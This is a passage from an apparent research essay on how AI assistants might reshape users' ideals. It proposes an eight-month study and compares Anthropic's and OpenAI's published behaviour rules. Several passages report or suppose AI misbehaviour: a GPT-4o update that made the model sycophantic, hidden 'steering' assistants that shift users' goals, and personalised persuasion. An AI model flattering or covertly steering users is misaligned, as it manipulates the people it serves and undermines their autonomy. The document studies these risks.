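Call a person's actual self A, their ideal self I and the assistant's profile P. Each is a list of ratings. The distance between two lists is the sum of the differences on each attribute:

distance(X, Y) = Σ |X − Y|

With 0 marking January and 1 marking July, the usual measure of progress is how far the gap between the two selves has closed:

gap closed = distance(A₀, I₀) − distance(A₁, I₁)

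This number hides which of the two moved. Three further indices separate the possibilities:

growth = distance(A₀, I₀) − distance(A₁, I₀)

lowering = distance(I₀, A₀) − distance(I₁, A₀)

adoption = distance(I₀, P) − distance(I₁, P)

Growth is positive if the person has become more like the ideal they had in January. Lowering is positive if their ideal has moved toward the person they already were. Adoption is positive if their ideal has moved toward the assistant's profile.

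Suppose three users start with the same ratings as the clerk, and their assistants all have the profile of steering assistant A.

| | Calm | Frank | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's actual self in January | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Everyone's ideal self in January | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| The assistant's profile | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Helped user in July: actual self | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Helped user in July: ideal self | 8 | 7 | 5 |
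| User persuaded to want less in July: actual self | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| User persuaded to want less in July: ideal self | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Remade user in July: actual self | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Remade user in July: ideal self | 8 | 3 | 9 |

Every user starts with a gap of 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. By July, the gap is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 for both the helped user and the user who wants less, and 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 for the remade user.

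| | Gap closed | Growth | Lowering | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuaded to want less | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Remade | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If a researcher first met these three users in July and asked how close they were to their ideals, they would all give the same answer. Only the January ratings distinguish them. The remade user is calmer, as she wanted in January, but also more ambitious than she wanted to be, so her growth is 0. Her ideal has moved 8 points and now matches the assistant's profile exactly.

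The indices aren't shares of a total, and the remade user's indices don't add up to the gap she closed. They can also overlap. The January ideal and the assistant's profile are both 8 on calmness, so a user who becomes calmer moves toward both. Adoption is easiest to detect on attributes where the ideal and the profile differ, which is another reason to randomise the profile.

Regression to the mean can also look like growth. It affects the journal and usual-life groups too, so the useful figure is a difference between groups:

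effect on growth = average growth with the assistant − average growth in the comparison group

Even then, A measures only what people believe about themselves. Researchers should therefore also calculate growth using friends' ratings of each person, keeping that person's own January ideal as the target.

### What panel models add

Monthly measurements would also let researchers examine the order of events. A simple correlation might show that users whose assistants affirm them more are closer to their ideals, but it can't show which came first. The cross-lagged panel model predicts each measure from both measures a month earlier:

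closeness now = a + b × closeness last month + c × affirmation last month + error

affirmation now = d + e × affirmation last month + f × closeness last month + error

"Closeness" means closeness to the January ideal. If two users were equally close last month but one received one more unit of affirmation, the coefficient c estimates how much closer that user will be this month. The coefficient f covers the reverse possibility, that a user's progress leads the assistant to give more affirmation.

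Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that this model can produce false effects when people differ in stable ways. For example, a cheerful person may report more affirmation and more closeness every month, even if neither causes the other. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* reports simulations with realistic assumptions in which the model was very likely to find effects that didn't exist.

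The random-intercept version, which Hamaker and colleagues proposed, first splits each score into three parts:

score = group average that month + the person's stable difference + that month's deviation

Suppose the group averages 5 for closeness every month while the clerk scores 6, 7 and 8. Her stable difference is about +2, and her deviations are roughly −1, 0 and +1. Researchers then apply the two equations to the deviations alone to test whether the clerk is closer to her ideal than usual in the month after her assistant affirmed her more than usual.

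The choice of model can change the answer. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, applied both models to six waves of data on 4,671 adolescents, covering smoking in films and their own smoking. The coefficients linking these two variables differed between the models in size, statistical significance and even sign.

*Spousal concordance and interdependence in depression among older adults* reports that husbands' and wives' stable levels of depression correlated at .52 in China, .42 in England and .31 in the United States. But when one spouse was more depressed than usual, this barely predicted the other's later depression. The coefficients ranged from .01 to .06, and in the main analysis only the English ones were significant. Someone who looked only at the correlation might have concluded that spouses strongly influence each other's mood.

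The random-intercept model needs at least three rounds of measurement, but Usami cites a review of 270 studies in which 39% had only two. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites a warning that estimates can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four rounds. A related model that also allows for measurement error needs at least four rounds and may need about ten to work well. *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) notes that some researchers still defend the original model, arguing that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences. Their objection matters for ideals because, if an assistant had changed a user's ideals before measurement began and those ideals then stayed the same, the random-intercept model would treat the change as part of the user's stable difference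 and miss it.

### Why panel models can't replace randomisation

In *These are not the effects you are looking for*, Rohrer and Murayama (2023) define the effect of a treatment on one person as the difference between what happens to them with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. But if researchers randomly assign people to receive the treatment or not, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect.

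Following the same people for months can rule out some rival explanations, such as stable personality, but not factors that change over time. Rohrer and Murayama give the example of a party that makes someone talkative at once and happier over the next few days. A researcher could wrongly conclude that talkativeness caused the happiness, even after adjusting for how happy the person was on the day of the party.

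A hospital stay by the clerk's father could mislead researchers in the same way. Her assistant might encourage her every night that week, and she might become calmer over the next month only because she got used to dealing with doctors. The random-intercept model can't rule this out unless researchers also measure the hospital visits. In the randomised study, about as many people in every group would have a relative fall ill, so illness would be unlikely to explain a difference between the groups.

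Panel models would still be useful within the study. Randomisation can show that the ideal-focused assistant increased growth, and panel models of the monthly scores could then suggest whether that growth came soon after encouragement or built up slowly.

### How many people the study would need

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of equal size, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

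people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. Among the Chapel Hill couples, the coefficient from affirmation to movement six months later was .14. Suppose an ideal-focused assistant provides one standard deviation more affirmation than a journal does, and that the link is causal. Then d is 0.14, and the study needs 15.68 / 0.0196 = 800 people in each group at the end.

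Some people will drop out. Of the 1,523 people who began the PEACH trial, only 36.2% answered the questionnaire after three months. At that rate, to end with 800 people per group, a study would have to start with 2,210 per group, or about 13,300 across six groups. If it paid people well enough to keep 80% of them, it could start with 1,000 per group.

Many people in the usual-life group will already have an assistant on their phones, which could shrink the difference between the groups. Suppose 90% of people in an assistant group use it as intended, while 30% of the usual-life group discuss their plans with an assistant that affects them equally. The difference would then fall from 0.14 to 0.14 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.084, and the number of people needed at the end would rise to about 2,220 per group. Adjusting for starting scores would reduce that number by about a third if they correlate at .6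 with final scores.

Dropout can also bias the results. People who finished the PEACH trial were somewhat more conscientious than those who left, according to both their own ratings and their friends'. In the proposed study, people might abandon an assistant that challenges them and stay with one that agrees with them. The people remaining in the two groups would then not be comparable. Researchers should keep sending questionnaires to people who stop using their assistant, and analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

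A study large enough to detect a change in the average may still miss a change in how much people differ, a limitation Rahman and colleagues note in their own experiment. If scores are normally distributed, a study with 50 people in each group would detect convergence only if the standard deviation were about a third lower in one group than in the other. With 800 people in each group, it would detect a difference of about a tenth.

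### Faults in the instruments

The couples researchers' movement scale is short and has people rate change directly, but it relies on memory. In their first study, the six ratings on each person's list were only loosely related to one another (a reliability of .61, where 1 is the maximum). This is unsurprising, since people can make progress on one goal, such as finishing a master's degree, without making progress on another, such as getting closer to God. It would be better to show people the list they made in January and ask about each item. Seeing the list might make people defend their old aims, so researchers could show it to a random half.

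When people list their goals in their own words, they can include aims that a questionnaire would leave out, but their lists are hard to compare. If the clerk writes "become a nurse" in January and "do something useful" in July, coders have to decide whether she has dropped her ideal or restated it. They should make that decision without knowing which assistant she used.

Self-concept clarity is how clear, consistent and stable a person's beliefs about themselves are. Measuring it would help show whether an assistant leaves users confused about who they are. But people can score high and still hold false beliefs about themselves. For example, an assistant that keeps telling a user she has a gift for business could give her a clear and stable belief that is wrong.

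Questionnaires about values can also show a change that didn't happen, because different sets of questions can produce different scores. The average scores from Rahman and colleagues' three sets differed by up to 0.37 points even when nobody's values had changed, which is about as large as the effect of the chatbots. The researchers varied the order of the sets to deal with this, but a study with monthly measurements would run out of new sets after the third round.

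They also express each value relative to a person's average rating, because some people rate everything highly. As a result, a rise in one value automatically lowers the others. A user who came to care more about success would appear to care less about other people even if her concern for them hadn't changed.

The questionnaires themselves can also change people. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which asking people to reflect on their values shifted those values, and another study in which a 30-minute exercise still had detectable effects four weeks later. Comparing groups removes such an effect only if it is the same in all of them. It may differ here because the clerk might discuss a questionnaire about her ideals with her assistant right after finishing it, which someone in the journal group can't do. A random third of each group should therefore skip the monthly questionnaires and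 answer only at the start and end.

Reflecting on oneself during coaching may also affect how people interpret the questions on the scales, as Olaru and colleagues note. After six months of talking about hospital wards, the clerk may compare her calmness with an emergency nurse's and rate herself lower than before, even though she has become calmer.

Self-ratings can change because people judge themselves by a new standard, even if the trait hasn't changed. Statisticians can detect some of these cases by testing whether the answers on a scale move together, as they should if the trait has changed. In the PEACH trial they often didn't. People who wanted to be more conscientious said they had become more productive (d = 0.64) and better organised (d = 0.42), but no more responsible. Their friends reported no significant change in any of these. People who wanted to be more extraverted rated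 themselves as much more sociable (d = 0.89) but not more assertive, while their friends did notice greater assertiveness. The test can't detect a new standard that shifts all the answers equally.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that when a language model estimates people's traits from their writing rather than from questionnaires, the scores can be weak approximations that apply only in the setting where researchers developed them. Users may have feelings they never mention, and many of the underlying scales suit Western users best.

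Users borrow an assistant's language, as Rahman and colleagues' participants did in their advice, so a program that read the clerk's messages might measure the assistant's way of talking instead of her beliefs. Researchers should test the program on text that people write without an assistant, and check separately in each group that its scores agree with questionnaires and friends' reports.

### Trials, field studies and simulations

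Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of studying long-term effects, and argue for combining them.

| Method | Strength | Weakness | Possible use here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Isolates the effect of an assistant's behaviour | Usually lasts only weeks; people drop out, and may act differently because they know researchers are watching | Testing whether assistants change ideals |
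| Field study of real conversations | Covers ordinary use by many kinds of people | Can't establish cause; companies hold most of the data | Checking whether patterns from the trial occur in everyday use |
| Simulation with AI-generated users | Exposes nobody to harm | Simulated people become unrealistic over long periods and may follow stereotypes | Checking the assistants before people meet them |

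Researchers should run simulations first. They could run thousands of conversations between the steering assistants and simulated clerks to check that each assistant encourages the intended attributes and doesn't, for example, tell people to resign. They shouldn't use simulations to predict how real people's ideals will change, because a simulated clerk behaves as its training data suggest a clerk would. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such simulations can't reveal new risks absent from those data.

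For the field study, users could donate their past conversations. These would cover years of ordinary use, but they wouldn't show a user's ideals in January unless the user mentioned them then. People who donate their chats may also differ from those who keep them private.

### Model updates, privacy and consent

A company may replace its model in the middle of an eight-month study. Rahman and colleagues named the exact model versions they used, but their sessions lasted only about half an hour. In a longer study, an update would reach all the assistant groups on the same day, so comparisons between them would still be fair, but the results would combine the effects of two models.

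Researchers could avoid updates by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, but by the end of the study, most people would be using something newer. Researchers could instead use a commercial model and start participants in different months. An update in June would then reach some people in their first month and others in their fifth, which would help separate the effects of the update from those of long use. Sending the assistant the same test questions every week would show whether its profile had drifted.

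The study would also collect months of private conversation, including details about husbands and mothers who never agreed to take part. Mitchell and colleagues recommend techniques that protect conversations during analysis, such as adding random noise to data before it leaves a person's device. If a program on the clerk's phone scored her conversations and sent back only the scores, nobody would need to read about her marriage. But nobody could check the scores, so some participants would have to agree to let people read their transcripts.

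Mitchell and colleagues also call for dynamic consent, which means asking people for consent again as a study goes on instead of relying on one form at the start. The clerk, for example, can't know in January what she will confide in April.

The steering assistants raise the hardest ethical problem. Rahman and colleagues told participants that their study was about giving advice and assessing language models, then revealed the real aim at the end, when people could withdraw their data. Over several months, a hidden attempt to make someone more ambitious could affect whether she quits her job, and withdrawing her data wouldn't reverse that decision. Researchers should tell participants from the start that some assistants encourage particular qualities, and let them leave at any time. This warning may weaken the influence, as showing people a chatbot's secret instructions did in Rauchfleisch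 and Jungherr's study. If so, a months-long study would underestimate the effect on people who don't expect to be influenced.

### Two tests at the end

After six months, a random half of each assistant group would stop using their assistant for two months while the rest carried on. If ideals drifted back only among those who stopped, the change depended on continued conversation. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found had almost disappeared by the next task, whereas the changes people reported after PEACH were still there three months after the coaching ended. But people wouldn't necessarily endorse a change just because it lasted. The clerk may still want a business career because she has already turned down her place at nursing school.

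The other test is for hidden influence. Researchers would show everyone who had used an assistant their January list, and tell a random half which attributes their assistant had encouraged. A week later, everyone would rate their ideals again. If those who were told returned to their January ideals more often than the others, the influence had partly depended on their not knowing about it. This would be evidence of manipulation but not proof, since some people may reject a good idea because they are annoyed at where it came from.

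### What the results would mean

All the results below are differences from the journal and usual-life groups, unless the table states otherwise.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| More growth, which friends also see, and more of the January steps completed | Affirmation |
| Self-ratings rise, but friends' ratings and behaviour don't | Probably enhancement |
| Less growth | Disaffirmation |
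| More lowering | The assistant persuaded people to want less, or helped them see what was realistic |
| Ideals move toward whichever steering profile the researchers assigned | Pygmalion influence |
| The same, and people who learn about the steering go back to their January ideals | Manipulation |
| Ideals move in one direction but vary as much as before | Common shift |
| Ideals or self-ratings vary less | Convergence |
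| Actual selves vary less and are further from people's January ideals | Harmful homogenisation, judged by those ideals |

The steering assistants would help researchers interpret the results for the ordinary assistant, which matters most to users. If the indices can't detect influence that researchers deliberately created, a score of zero for the ordinary assistant would be weak evidence that it has no influence. If they can, and users of the ordinary assistant also move toward its coded profile more than people who keep a journal do, the assistant is probably reshaping some users' goals or self-concepts.

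Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If an assistant increased growth by 2 points in half of its users and reduced it by 2 in the other half, the average effect would be zero. Li and colleagues recommend looking at subgroups but caution that poorly designed subgroup analyses are unreliable. Researchers should therefore choose a few subgroups in advance, such as people with low self-efficacy.

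Even a perfect study could show only that people who used the assistant changed more, on average, than similar people who kept a journal. It could not show for certain what the assistant did to one particular clerk, because nobody can observe the year she would have had without it.

It also couldn't show which changes are bad. Li and colleagues point out that people often seek advice to change, and the table's use of January ideals as the standard is a choice. If the clerk who tried catering and the clerk who was flattered have the same ratings, the indices can't tell them apart. The transcripts could, but how much the difference should count is a moral question that more measurements wouldn't answer.

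## What should an assistant do when its user's aims are in play?

Developers have to decide how an assistant should answer someone like the payroll clerk long before anyone finishes an eight-month study. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document describing how they want their models to behave, and both cover flattery, reliance and users' right to run their own lives.

### What the developers' rules require

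*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the reasoning behind it. The comparison here uses the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes in the next two updates concerned teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits.

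| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection | Models should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance; users can't override this |
| Flattery | Claude should avoid it, out of concern for the user's wellbeing | Models should avoid it by default |
| Autonomy | Claude may voice concerns but should respect users' decisions about their own lives | Models should give users as much freedom as is safe, and nobody may use them to manipulate people |
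| Long-term interests | Claude should give weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic | OpenAI undertakes to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or wasted time |

The companies differ most over how much a model should judge for itself. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of meeting people's needs. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and users can override the lower-ranked ones. It argues that if its models obeyed only the instructions they thought good for society, the company would be deciding what is moral for everyone.

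Suppose that the night before an interview, the clerk asks for encouragement and no criticism. An OpenAI model should normally go along with this, while Claude should also consider what is good for her in the long run. That night, the two would probably send much the same reply.

Anthropic's test for reliance allows for people who just want something done. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. But if the clerk has said she wants to write better, an assistant that drafts all her letters is encouraging the wrong kind of reliance. The assistant also has to guess what she would endorse on reflection. Askell and colleagues warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

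### Do models follow the rules?

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of its own models, which used 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the company's Model Spec. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and also got the highest score. Guo and Wolfe checked the scoring guides against human judgements, but a model may still be lenient with answers like its own. There were also fewer than three conversations for each point, so a model could score 89% overall and still behave poorly on flattery. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* raises the concern that people who talk to an assistant at length can get into a loop in which it keeps validating their views, but this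 test can't detect that because its conversations were short, simple, everyday ones.

Some gaps between the rules and the models are deliberate, since OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Others are mistakes. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Spec. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different feedback signals, which is the risk of training on what users like. Anthropic's figure for sycophancy in conversations seeking personal guidance comes from real use, but it covers only one of the constitution's many requirements. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that all developers should report how closely their models follow their published rules and how they ensure it.

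### Asking about ideals before advising

If the clerk asks whether to accept a promotion in payroll, the answer depends on whether she still wants to be a nurse, which she could tell the assistant in one sentence. OpenAI's description of the Spec includes working to understand the user's goals and giving critical feedback when appropriate.

The evidence that asking users about their ideals helps is indirect. Guiding questions improved the goals people wrote for themselves, and the couples research suggests that skilled partners know what someone is aiming for. None of these studies compared an assistant that asks with an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

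*Rewriting the Self* offers some evidence about what happens when an assistant guesses its user's aims. GPT-4o rewrote 28 people's accounts of a stressful experience, trying to include values and goals that it had to infer from the accounts. On five-point scales, participants rated the new version 0.61 points closer than their own to the person they aspired to be, but 1.29 points further from who they were now. Their sense of ownership fell by 1.93 points.

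Some participants found the rewritten account encouraging, but others felt it set too high a standard for them. One man, whose visa status prevented him from visiting his family, dismissed as "empty talk" the model's suggestion that he could find ways to stay connected. Nearly all the participants were graduate students. Nobody read a version written by a person, so the study can't show whether a friend would have guessed better. It does suggest that a model can write someone a plausible ideal that they don't feel able to live up to.

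Asking is also risky, because a list of someone's ideals is intimate information that reveals what she is ashamed of now and what would tempt her. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, when given the demographic details of the people it debated, had an 81.7% higher chance than a human opponent of increasing their agreement. The clerk's hopes would probably be more useful to a persuader than her age and occupation. An assistant could reduce this risk by asking only when its answer depends on her aims, and by storing her reply only if she agrees.

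### Disagreeing on grounds the user accepts

Suppose the assistant thinks the clerk is about to make a mistake. It could argue from something she already cares about, for example that a year's savings would let her finish the course and look after patients for longer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people want advisers that reason this way.

They measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK with a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. Three chatbots gave advice on each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table shows one dilemma as it appeared to someone who ranked benevolence above achievement. The choice was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare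 a work presentation. The table's last column covers all eight dilemmas.

| What matched the person's values | Recommendation | Reason given | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reason | Go to the party | Being there shows you care about her | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reason only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for her includes not overextending yourself | 40% |

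Park and colleagues conclude that people favoured an adviser that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision, and suggest that people may value an alternative if it is based on something they care about.

The numbers have a simpler explanation. People may have ignored the reasons and picked whichever chatbot recommended what they were already inclined to do. Two of the chatbots recommended the option that a person's values favoured, and the third recommended the other. If people leaned toward the first option in 60 dilemmas out of 100, the first two chatbots would each get about 30% of the choices and the third would get 40%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

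The study can't rule this out, because it inferred people's preferred decisions from the questionnaire instead of asking for them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that someone's values may not match what they would decide. They had written a fourth reply for each dilemma, recommending the second option on the basis of the other value (here, staying home for the sake of achievement), but each participant saw only three. Had participants seen all four, the researchers could have checked whether reasons mattered for both options. They could check only one, and the difference between the two chatbots that recommended it was not significant.

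Participants then considered using the same chatbots for new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close. This time, none of the three was significantly more popular than the others, including the dissenting chatbot they had preferred before. Participants also declined all three more often as the chatbot's role grew, from 12% of cases when they would only consult it to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks were different from the others, and all the choices were hypothetical. But the consulting and acting questions used the same six situations, so the difference between them is good evidence that people who would take an assistant's advice may not want it to act for them.

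### Why people also prefer agreement

Eder and colleagues found that people prefer assistants that agree with them. They had 1,000 UK adults spend three to five minutes discussing a public issue, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

Participants trusted the model more (standardised coefficient 0.22) and were more satisfied (0.16) the closer its position was to their own. Similarity in personality had little effect, and introverts rated the introverted model lower than extroverts did.

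If participants in the dilemma study were choosing advice that matched their own inclinations, the two studies agree. If they wanted a dissenting adviser, both results could still hold, because the situations were so different. Someone comparing three pieces of advice about a decision they haven't made has a reason to want a second opinion, while someone who has just spent five minutes arguing about taxes with a chatbot has already made up their mind. That chatbot also hadn't been told to argue from the user's values. To test whether people choose advice that matches their inclinations, researchers could ask them what they would do in each dilemma, then show them all four replies.

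Liking an assistant also didn't mean being influenced by it. Participants rated the agreeing model as more persuasive, but their opinions moved further after they talked to the disagreeing one. Regression to the mean would explain some of this, but the experiment had no control group that skipped the conversation, so we can't tell how much.

An assistant can argue from a user's values without serving them. In all eight dilemmas, the researchers could use the same value to justify opposite decisions. An assistant that knew the clerk cared about looking after people could use that to persuade her to go into nursing, or to stay in payroll so that she could support her father. If it gave her the best case for each choice, she could judge better.

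### Varying or disclosing the personality

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a base style and adjust qualities such as warmth, but people who leave the settings alone get the company's default. In January 2026, OpenAI made one model's default personality more conversational, then made the same model more measured in tone less than three weeks later.

If a shared default pulls users in the same direction, giving different users assistants with different personalities might prevent that. The experiment with GPT-5 suggests this would barely reduce trust, which averaged 3.42 out of 5 for the extroverted model and 3.37 for the introverted one. Nobody has tested whether it would keep users more varied. It also wouldn't protect any individual user from drifting, since the clerk could still drift toward whichever personality her assistant had.

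Telling users what an assistant is trying to do may help more. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked to a companion chatbot called Day over several weeks. Day followed a hidden strategy of either digging deeper into a subject or repeatedly changing it. In a final interview, the researchers showed participants this strategy, Day's goals, its profile of them and the memories it had kept.

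Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted by seeing how Day worked. Afterwards, 12 of the 22 wanted to set limits themselves, such as telling Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". Yun and colleagues recommend making this information available on demand, so that people who would rather not see it don't have to. The study was small and had no comparison group, but its results fit Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that a chatbot persuaded people less once they had seen its secret instructions.

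Disclosure is harder when nobody has written the strategy down. A developer would have to measure what the clerk's assistant encourages before it could tell her that the assistant tends to encourage ambition.

### Letting users see and edit what it remembers

OpenAI notes that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. Yet the assistant's picture of the clerk may depend on what is stored in memory. If that record overstates her interest in nursing, she can correct it only if she can see it.

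Memory affected how much people told Day. Thirteen of the 22 participants shared more when it remembered details, and eight deliberately held things back for privacy. One wasn't worried about an AI judging her but thought that "the Internet would judge me". Being able to delete an entry might reassure people like her, or it might encourage them to reveal more. The study didn't test editing, so its results don't show which.

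Even an accurate record of someone's aims can press her to keep ones she has outgrown. If the clerk loses interest in nursing in June, an assistant that keeps bringing up the ideal she held in January may make her feel that she is letting somebody down. It would help if the assistant stored each aim in her own words, with a date, and treated an old one as something she once said. It could then mention that aim when she is about to do something that conflicts with it, and ask whether it still matters to her.

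Editing also lets users flatter themselves. The clerk might delete the note that she had to sit down when a nurse changed her father's dressing, and the assistant would then advise her as if she had no trouble with blood. She is entitled to do this, but she would get worse advice about which ward to start on.

### The case for just answering the question

Some people will find all this intrusive and think an assistant should mostly answer the question and leave users to look after their own ideals. Both companies' documents give this view some support. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and they consider excessive caution a real drawback. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first asks the user to justify the business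 ethically.

The dilemma study adds two reasons for restraint. If participants were choosing by recommendation, their measured values pointed to the wrong decision about 40% of the time, so an assistant that knows someone's values can still misjudge what she wants to do. Participants with stronger priorities were also more likely to turn down all the chatbots. They did so in 17% of choices about consulting among the third with the strongest priorities, compared with 5% among the third with the weakest. This result is exploratory, but it suggests that people who know what they want have less use for an adviser built around their values.

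This view is right about most questions. If the clerk asks when nursing applications close, she needs a date. It is less convincing when she asks whether to resign, because an assistant can't recommend anything without assuming something about what she wants. Even if it only listed the considerations, it would still be choosing which ones to mention. Asking her what she hopes to get from nursing would take a minute. If she replies that she has already decided and only wants help with the letter, the assistant should write the letter.
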